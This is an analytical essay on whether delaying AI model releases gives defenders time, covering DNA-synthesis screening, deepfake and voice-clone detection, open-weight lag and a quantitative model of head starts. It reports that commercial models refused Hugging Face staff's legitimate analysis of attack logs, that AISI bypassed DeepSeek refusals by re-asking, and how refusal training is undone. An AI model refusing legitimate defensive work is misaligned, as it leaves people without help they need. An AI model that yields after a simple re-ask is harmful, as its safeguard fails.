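The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be fully in force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers it much stronger than the framework. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. The main changes are to checking and enforcement:

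| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that suppliers screen | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST, which will verify screening tools and try to defeat them |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening tools also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Covers their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

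Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on.

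*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that specialists quoted by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt, who had proposed universal screening in 2022, hoped the rules would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it.

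Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the US market. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for a legal requirement to screen in a June 2026 open letter, as did leading American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year, so even on that schedule the rules might not exist until early 2028.

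*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the European Union, New Zealand and the United States have put forward guidance or legislation. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States.

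### Weeks for a patch, years for a rule

An AI developer can realistically wait long enough for screening companies to update their software, but not for a government to write and enforce a new rule:

| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| First patch for the screening tools | 1–2 weeks |
| Anthropic's head start for defenders before Fable 5 | 9 weeks |
| Open-weight lag, as estimated by Ee and Kraprayoon | 8 months |
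| Staged release of GPT-2 | 9 months |
| Microsoft's confidential work on a broader repair | 10 months |
| US funding rules, from the first framework to full force | Almost 3½ years |

A delay can still help if a rule is already due to take effect. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that would help people make dangerous DNA sequences. If the developer releases it immediately, the model will be available for nine months before the new US policy is fully in force. Waiting six months would reduce that to three. The delay helps only if attackers have no substitute for the model, and only with orders that the policy covers.

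Privately funded buyers have no such date. Waiting six months would postpone the danger, but the same gaps would remain when the model came out unless Congress or the suppliers used the time to close them. A developer that wants to wait for screening therefore needs to know which rules are about to take effect, whom they cover, and how well the screening software performs.

### Why public release is a poor test

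Software companies can learn from attacks because most do limited damage. A bank, for example, can restore its systems and repair the flaw before the next attack. An engineered virus, however, could keep spreading after the DNA synthesis company had corrected its screening software and the AI developer had withdrawn the model. Alexanian notes that only a few countries controlled COVID-19, and that a virus as deadly as the 1918 influenza could kill far more people.

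The argument is weaker for toxins, which don't spread from person to person. A toxin attack could still kill people, but it would be more like a conventional attack than a pandemic. Most of the proteins in the Microsoft study were toxins, so its encouraging result applies mainly to the less catastrophic danger.

Biological attacks are also too rare to reveal much about how well screening works. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 10% a year with weak screening and 1% with strong screening. The chance of five years without an attack would then be 59% with weak screening and 95% with strong screening, so a country that had gone five years without one could not tell with any confidence which kind of screening it had. A company that fills a dangerous order by mistake may also never find out.

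Deliberate testing produces much more evidence. Wittmann and colleagues tested the tools on more than 70,000 cases without making a single toxin. NIST's planned tests of suppliers could show whether companies use the tools properly, which testing the software alone can't. Testers try only the methods they think of, and public release might expose others, but the harm from a pandemic would far outweigh the value of learning about those methods from it.

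### Whether governments will act without an incident

Supporters of early exposure can reply that legislators won't pass laws against a danger nobody sees. American history partly supports this. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes screening as the product of "reactive steps" by government and private organisations after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Hopkins lists biosecurity incidents, national security concerns and industry support among the reasons for the recent political momentum.

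But the poliovirus synthesis was a scientific demonstration, not an attack. Microsoft now uses its own study in the same way, to argue for the Senate bill. Governments can evidently respond to a controlled demonstration. However, 24 years after the poliovirus work, the United States still has no screening law that covers the whole market, and a real attack would probably have led to one sooner.

Releasing a dangerous model early would be a reckless way to create that pressure, since nobody could ensure that the first incident was small. NIST's tests might create some of it more safely. If NIST published the share of suppliers that failed, without naming them or explaining how they failed, Congress would have a current measure of the problem and attackers would learn little they could use.

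## Deepfakes and cloned voices: can a detector be built before release?

Microsoft could test DNA screening in advance because the protein design tools it needed were already public. Someone building a detector for an unreleased text, video or voice generator has no samples of its output unless the developer shares them. The material argument, that defenders need the model or its output, is therefore strongest here. But detectors are only one defence against fakes. A bank, for example, can stop accepting a voice as a password without having samples of cloned voices.

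### How a detector tells real from generated

Most detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect real and generated examples, label them, and adjust the software until it usually gives the right label. The developers don't specify which features the software should use, so it may rely on any difference between the two sets.

One difference between human and generated text comes from how a language model chooses words. The model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random. To avoid strange choices, it often picks only from the likeliest words, such as those that together make up 96% of the probability. People sometimes use words from the other 4%. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being in the likely group, a 100-word passage will contain only likely words about 1.7% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰). A model limited to the likely group never uses other words,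 so a long passage with no unlikely words was probably generated.

Which words count as unlikely depends on the model, however, so a detector based on a different model will classify some words differently. Image, video and voice generators also leave traces that vary with their design, so a detector trained on one generator's traces can miss another's.

### What the experiments of 2019 found

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, tested which software could best recognise articles written by Grover, their fake-news generator. They trained each detector on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones, then asked it to classify new articles one at a time. Guessing would have been right half the time. The results for articles by the largest Grover were:

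| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest version | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle version | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model for analysing text | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, a simple classifier based on short word sequences | 11 million | 63.8% |

The paper's summary compares 92% for Grover with 73% for the best alternative, although the detailed results put that alternative at 70%. Both comparisons exaggerate the benefit of having the generator itself, because the 92% Grover detector had over four times as many parameters as any rival. When the models were the same size, Grover led GPT-2 by about nine percentage points.

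Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave "little recourse" against attackers. They also noted that training the largest Grover model had cost only about $25,000, which a determined propagandist could afford.

OpenAI's results with GPT-2 partly contradicted them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that doesn't generate text and has a different design from GPT-2. After training on GPT-2's output, the detector recognised text from the full-size model with about 95% accuracy, and it consistently outperformed a detector of similar capacity built from GPT-2. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's output but not its weights.

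Defenders needed output from the version they were trying to detect. A detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was 79% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 96% for one trained on the largest model's own text. Releasing the small model alone would therefore have given defenders poor training data. OpenAI avoided this problem in May 2019 by publishing samples from all four sizes while still withholding the two largest.

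Sharing the samples privately would probably have produced an equally good detector, since a few thousand articles were enough. But publishing the samples reached more researchers and gave little help to propagandists, who wanted new articles on subjects of their choice. For building a detector, releasing the samples and keeping the weights private was better than releasing both or neither.

Samples are less useful against people who retrain the model. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing, and Grover then missed most of the output. But it flagged a small percentage and almost never flagged human writing, so an investigator with 1,000 posts from one network of accounts might have enough evidence to suspect that a machine wrote some of them. Another partner, the University of Texas at Austin, was studying how well detectors work on retrained versions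 under a private agreement, so even this research didn't require a public release.

A detector trained on one generator works better on another if the two generators are closely related. Zellers and colleagues found that a detector trained on Grover's articles recognised news written by the largest GPT-2, which shares Grover's design, with 96% accuracy. Facebook researchers found that their detectors worked well on models of similar size trained on similar data, but much worse when the training data differed.

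When fakes are rare, even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the articles it flags. If 100 of a website's 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the fake and the genuine ones, it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine articles, so about five in six flags are wrong.

### Fakes from outside the laboratory

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI, usually to show a person doing or saying something they did not. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had encountered in 2024. The researchers gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

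A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of the leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall would reduce even a perfect detector to guessing, so these detectors had lost most of their ability to tell fakes from genuine items.

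Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones that the researchers retrained on some of the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The paper also cites a test in which leading detectors did little better than chance on images chosen because they had fooled people, and another in which simply lowering the quality of a fake defeated most open-source detectors.

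Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *VIGIL* (2026) tested detectors trained on fakes from three older image generators, using five levels of difficulty. The first level used new images from familiar generators. Later levels used related generators, then ones that work on different principles, and the last used social media images that were made by unknown methods and had been compressed or resized by websites. Existing detectors fell further behind at the higher levels.

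Scores on the standard tests have meanwhile kept rising. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of this apparent progress to "shortcut learning", in which a detector relies on an accidental feature of the test material. For example, if researchers saved all the fake videos in one file format and all the genuine ones in another, a detector could score perfectly by recognising the format. It would be useless on a website that converts every upload to the same format.

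Detectors that do well on older collections of videos often fail on generators they were not trained on, so *DF26* (September 2026) introduced a harder test that uses current generators. The test has 271 real videos and 2,420 generated ones, all of people speaking in public or to a camera. Software that called every video fake would be 90% accurate on this test, which is one reason to distrust a detector advertised with a single accuracy figure.

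The exposure claim is therefore mostly right about detectors for fakes in circulation. A developer can supply clean samples before release, but not the versions that thousands of users will later make by editing and compressing the model's output and combining it with that of other tools. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* proposes a detector that its operators keep updating, much as antivirus companies update their products. They would need recent fakes for as long as the detector is in use.

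### Defences that don't depend on spotting a fake

A provenance record shows where a genuine file came from. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed note of how it made the file, and changing the file without updating the record breaks the signature. Camera makers and news organisations can adopt this before a particular generator exists. But a missing record proves little while most genuine photographs lack one, so the system will be useful only once many companies have joined, which is likely to take years.

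A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a generator's output so that the developer's software can recognise that output later. It can be ready on the day of release. Like other safeguards, though, it covers only one developer's model, and users may be able to remove it if the model's weights are open.

Websites can also look at how accounts behave instead of what they post. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recommended checking how quickly an account produces text and how many accounts share an internet address. These signs can reveal a spam campaign whether people or machines wrote the messages. OpenAI expected these signs to become more important because a good enough generator would eventually produce text that was statistically no different from human writing.

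The simplest defences are procedures. In one well-known fraud, a finance worker at a multinational company in Hong Kong sent criminals $25 million on the instructions of a fake chief financial officer. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) describes a call with a cloned voice, while *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (Schwab, 2026) describes a video conference that also included imitations of other colleagues. Whichever account is right, the worker could have exposed the fraud by hanging up and calling the real officer on a known number.

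Schwab, an American brokerage, gives its customers the same advice, and one customer describes a family code word for checking who is calling. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* explains that people in Britain can dial 159 to reach their own bank. These measures would also stop a talented human mimic, and nobody has to update them when a better voice generator appears. But code words can leak, and people skip these checks when they are rushed or frightened, which is how fraudsters try to make them feel.

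Losses have continued. Goldstein and Sattar estimate that voice fraud against banks rose roughly 30% in 2025. In October 2026, McConvey reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram.

### Voice Engine and the banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by saying a set phrase over the phone, which software compares with a stored "voiceprint". This check was publicly known to be weak before AI could clone voices well. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*.

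In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can read any text aloud in a person's voice from a 15-second recording of their speech. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company began demonstrating it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. OpenAI hired actors for the few preset voices that the model powered in its products, and let a small group of partners test custom voices.

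On 29 March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced that the company would not yet release its custom-voice tool widely. OpenAI hoped the preview would encourage society to prepare, and its first recommendation was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. This is one of the clearest examples of a developer using the preparation rationale, because OpenAI named a specific defence for others to put in place and said they should do so whether or not it ever released the model. It did not set a date. The tool was still not widely available in June 2024.

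By then the adaptation buffer had ended. In February 2023, 13 months before the announcement, the Vice journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his voice to get into his own Lloyds Bank account. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he made the copy from five minutes of speech with a free service from ElevenLabs. Withholding Voice Engine could still deny thieves a tool that needed a shorter recording, but they could already clone voices without it.

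In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to six of the largest banks that offered voice authentication. He and other senators compared the replies and found no "uniform and robust" approach to cloned voices, according to the committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*.

OpenAI's recommendation had little visible effect on the banks. Two months later, Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice authentication, partly to shorten waiting times (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). Late in 2024, a BBC reporter passed Santander's and Halifax's checks by playing a cloned voice saying "my voice is my password" (BBC, *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*).

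On 22 July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for financial institutions to still accept voiceprints, because AI had "fully defeated" them. Bowman, the Fed vice chair hosting the discussion, replied that new ways of verifying people might be something to work on together (Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’*, 2025). Altman also predicted that a bad actor would soon release a tool for faking authentication, since it was not very hard to do (Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*). Cox had already faked it with a free commercial service more than two years earlier.

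Many banks were responding to deepfakes, but seldom by dropping voice checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports a spring 2025 survey of 125 banking and payments executives. A third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, another 47% were preparing, and 20% had no formal plan. Bankers and analysts mostly favoured adding another check, such as a PIN or security question, alongside the voice check. That September, JPMorganChase added an optional extra step for customers who log in to its app with biometrics (American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*).

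In 2026 some companies were still adding voice authentication while others were withdrawing it. Amazon had set 20 May as the end of support for its caller-identification service, although a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* attributed the decision to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. In August, Microsoft announced that it would add voice authentication to its call-centre software, with one-time passwords as an option (*Dynamics 365 Contact Center*, 2026). Piedmont Advantage, an American credit union, had planned to introduce voice authentication at the start of the year (Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*).

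Lloyds Bank, whose *Voice ID* Cox had fooled, was still offering the service in November 2026, 45 months after his test. The bank tells customers that their voice is unique and advises against enrolling with a speech synthesiser, because some synthesisers share a voice. HSBC, which also calls its service *Voice ID*, was still telling offshore customers in July that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice".

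The banks' best defence is that a voice alone may not be enough to get into an account. Wells Fargo told KQED that it always requires another form of identification (*Why does my bank want my voice to login*). Santander's system recognised the BBC reporter's registered phone number before it asked for his voice. The journalists' tests show only that a clone can pass the voice check, and thieves may find it easier to trick customers into moving the money themselves.

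But if a clone always passes, a voice and a PIN together are no safer than the PIN alone. Some companies try to detect clones so that the voice check still adds security. Schwab says that its Voice ID examines the caller's device, network and background noise and can tell when a voice is synthetic, but the company gives no test results. A bank that takes this approach relies partly on a detector to protect its accounts, and detectors have trouble with new generators.

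The publicity around Firesheep led social networks to adopt encryption sooner, but years of public demonstrations did not persuade Lloyds to stop using voice checks. A longer delay to Voice Engine would probably not have changed that. A financial regulator's rule setting a fixed end date for voice checks could have, and it would not have required anyone to hear samples from the model.

### What a few months could add

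How much a delay helps depends on what each defence is waiting for:

| Defence | What it needs | What a delay of a few months could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for the new model's unaltered output | Samples from the version that the developer will release | Time to train and test the detector |
| Detector for fakes in circulation | A continuing supply of recent fakes | A better starting point, but no substitute for later updates |
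| Watermark | Work by the developer | Time to build and test it, for that model only |
| Provenance records | Adoption by camera makers, publishers and websites | Probably only a few more adopters |
| Call-backs and code words | A decision, and training for staff | Time for the training |
| Replacing voice authentication | A decision, and another way to identify callers | Time to move customers over, once the bank has decided |

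The first row offers a developer the most certain benefit. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes from generators it was trained on and 55% of those from any other, and a new model will soon produce a fifth of all fakes. If the detector is trained on samples from every generator except the new one, it will catch 83% of fakes after the model's release. If the developer shared samples beforehand, that would rise to 90%. The developer would have to send them early enough for the detector's makers to retrain it and for banks and websites to install the update, but would not have to give anyone the model.

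## Whom does a delay hold back?

A few months' delay helps detector makers and software maintainers only if attackers have to wait too. Attackers don't have to wait if they can download, steal or buy access to a comparable model. The value of a delay therefore depends on how soon different attackers can get such a model and whether defenders finish their work before then.

### How far behind open-weight models are

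Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to track because their release dates and test scores are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model's weights came out with the first date a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different ages on a common scale.

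By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind in July 2026. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

The gap then grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning defences, because it measures how long people had to wait for an open model as good as Fable 5.1.

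Other estimates use an average instead of a single model. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with each round of releases.

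A model can be close to the leaders overall but further behind at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

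AISI gives the simulated attack less weight because it has few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls during the attack may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The newest estimate for cyber skills, from October, is in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity, the best-scoring open model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

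| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score of the best open model, on its release day | 64 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Overall score, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

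A reasonable guess is therefore that open models trail the leading closed models by about half a year in hacking and by two to four months in general ability. Neither guess is reliable for a model that is a large advance on its predecessors. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So Uren was premature in declaring in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over Mythos moot.

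All these comparisons with closed models start from a release date, so they are awkward to apply to a model that its developer is holding back. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open equivalent appears in August. The measured lag is four months, but defenders who received the model in January had a seven-month head start. If the public release didn't help the open model's developer, releasing in January would have lengthened the measured lag without changing the August date.

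American rules on open releases could lengthen the lag only to a limited extent. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind, roughly three months further back than the leading Chinese model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

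### Theft, copying and borrowed access

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't lag behind its developer. If a state steals them and keeps the copy to itself, comparisons of public models won't reveal the theft. Even Hendrycks and colleagues concede that protecting weights from the most capable states is impractical.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Rivals can't easily collect answers from a model that only a few vetted defenders can use, so withholding could be more useful than the open-weight lag suggests. But distillation doesn't seem to explain much of the recent progress. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, concluded that distillation from American models contributed at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength, and credited the rest to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and other familiar ingredients.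 If so, withholding a model would slow a company like Moonshot only slightly. This is one observer's judgement of one model, though, and a weaker developer might depend much more on distillation.

Attackers can also use the restricted model itself. There were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, and this risk grows with every member added to a programme like Glasswing. Such access is less useful to an attacker than a stolen copy, because the developer still runs the model and can cut off an intruder it notices. But it can begin on the first day of a head start, while an open-weight equivalent takes months to appear. British authorities have reported that access to commercial models is being illegally resold, which suggests that some attackers prefer to buy access.

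A substitute for a delayed model only has to be able to do the task at hand. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached Firefox's users. The model turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits that needed a single click, for roughly $1,000 each, so a model six months behind is good enough for this kind of attack.

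The result also shows a drawback of giving defenders access first. The more flaws they fix during their head start, the more patches attackers can study with older open models.

### Moonshot removes its hacking data

An open-weight developer can also try to avoid supplying the substitute. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company tested the effect on its own set of tasks, which involve exploiting real software flaws:

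| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the rest of the training had raised the score by far more, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. An attacker who wanted the lost capability could also download DeepSeek's model. The uncut version would have set a new record for open models on this test, so Moonshot did hold the frontier back a little by not releasing it, but other developers can also advance that frontier.

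Removing the data probably protects for longer than training a model to refuse. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. To restore what Moonshot left out, a user would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. A state or a well-funded criminal group could do that, but someone who wants to make money quickly might not bother.

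### Three groups that wait

That difference between attackers is central to Commey's model. Sophisticated attackers can seek substitutes if a developer withholds its AI model, while opportunistic attackers act mainly when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get. The third group is the many scattered defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers, who are not on any developer's list of partners.

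Commey gives each group a rate at which it finds substitutes. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. When an attacker has several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose theft would take an attacker five years on average (0.2 a year), copying a little over three years (0.3), and waiting for an open-weight release eight months (1.5). The total is 2 a year. If the developer then made theft and copying impossible, the average wait would rise only from six months to eight.

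Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over scattered defenders when the attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's main example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model would have given both groups access to it, raising the attackers' chance of having the model or a substitute by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

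Attackers could well be faster than defenders to put a new model to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a foreign intelligence service can afford but a rural hospital can't. Defenders also have to obey the law, so they can't use stolen weights or resold accounts.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions can hold back defenders. The company's staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agent. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Safeguards, rather than a delayed release, got in their way, but they needed an open-weight model just as an attacker might have. Commey suggests that organisations such as power companies keep a tested model of their own for emergencies, or arrange special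 access with a developer beforehand.

Some defenders, however, can find substitutes for the model faster than attackers can. Google and Microsoft, for example, have strong models of their own. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at 0.2, releasing the model raises attackers' expected capability after a year by almost four times as much as it raises defenders'. A developer therefore needs to ask which defenders and attackers its decision affects.

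### Why withholding can still be right

A developer may be right to delay a release even when sophisticated attackers are faster than defenders, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model. Releasing it would give them nearly all of its capability at once.

In a hypothetical case, full access would let defenders prevent 100 units of harm and let sophisticated attackers cause 80. At Commey's rates, an immediate release adds 50% of the defenders' total and 39% of the attackers' within a year of the decision, so it prevents 50 units and causes 31. If the release also lets opportunistic attackers cause 10 units, the harm totals 41 units and releasing is better. If they cause 30 instead, while the sophisticated attackers are just as fast as before, the harm totals 61 units and the developer should have withheld the model.

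It is hard to judge how much harm opportunistic attackers would do with a stronger model. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security specialist Sanabria (2026) wrote in September that these attackers don't really need newly discovered flaws, because they can still exploit plenty that are years old. He expected them to adopt AI quickly if it could do the whole job. The NCSC's account of the autumn's attacks fits this, as the attackers used AI tools to find old mistakes more easily. This group might therefore gain little from a model that only finds new flaws, but a great deal from one that can break into a company from start to finish, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test.

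Opportunistic attackers also find substitutes before long. At advertised prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model was clearly weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that in 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics chips were matching the leading models' performance within a year. That agrees with Toner's point that a given capability keeps getting cheaper. Once somebody has built an easy-to-use tool around an open-weight model, withholding the model that first had the capability does little to stop even casual criminals.

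### The chance of being ready in time

Commey also works out how likely a head start is to succeed. Selected defenders receive the model on the first day and the public gets it after *τ* years. The head start works if the defence is in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders put protections in place at a rate of *μ* a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, the chance of success is

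*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first part is the chance that, if one side finishes before the public release, it is the defender. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

A long head start can be almost worthless. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), and the head start is one year. The defenders' chance of success is about 0.11. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise this, because the defenders would still win only one race in nine.

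A rough calculation for Project Glasswing can use the 77 days that an average repair takes from report to installation, which gives *μ* ≈ 4.74 per year. An eight-month wait for an open-weight substitute, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimated, gives *λ* = 1.5 per year. The nine weeks between Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5 then give a 0.50 chance that a repair is installed in time. The 24 weeks that came out best in Landolt and colleagues' game give a 0.72 chance. At these rates, no head start could raise the chance above 0.76.

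The chance is lower with more recent estimates of the lag:

| Average wait for a substitute | 63-day head start | 168-day head start | Unlimited head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 6.5 months | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 months | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 64 days | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a 63-day head start, whether the substitute takes four months or eight makes little difference, because the public release usually comes first. Halving the average repair time to 38.5 days would help much more. The same head start would then succeed 73% of the time if the substitute took eight months. Matching that rate with the slower repairs would require a 168-day head start, so users would get the model 15 weeks later.

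These figures depend heavily on the model's assumption that each side's chance of finishing on any given day stays the same, however long it has been working. If every repair took exactly 77 days and every substitute exactly eight months, a 63-day head start would always fail and a 168-day one would always succeed. Real repairs fall between these two cases, since some computers update overnight and others take months.

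For open-weight models, the assumption is probably too pessimistic about the first few weeks. With an eight-month average, it implies a 23% chance of a substitute within 63 days. None of the five releases Raschka names came within 63 days of the closed model it matched, although Kimi K3.1 Pro took only a day longer. The assumption fits theft or unauthorised access better, because either could happen at any time.

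Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently and that the developer keeps to its announced date. The first assumption is doubtful because an open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day, even if not all of them can run it. The formula covers only a single typical defence, so a 0.50 chance for one repair doesn't mean that half of all the software an attacker might choose will be safe. It also leaves out patches that don't work, partners who leak the model, and what attackers learn from the patches.

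The open-weight lag is also only a stand-in for *λ*. A published model may be too expensive for one attacker to run, and another may have stolen a better model months earlier. Commey warns that the available evidence doesn't show how long sophisticated attackers take.

### Which policy comes out best

To compare whole policies, Commey adds the benefits to ordinary users and the harms from opportunistic attackers and from being unable to recall published weights. None of the numbers comes from data. With his main set of numbers, the best policy is to give defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. He says not to read this as a recommendation, because his calculation allows two years at most and the result is close to that limit.

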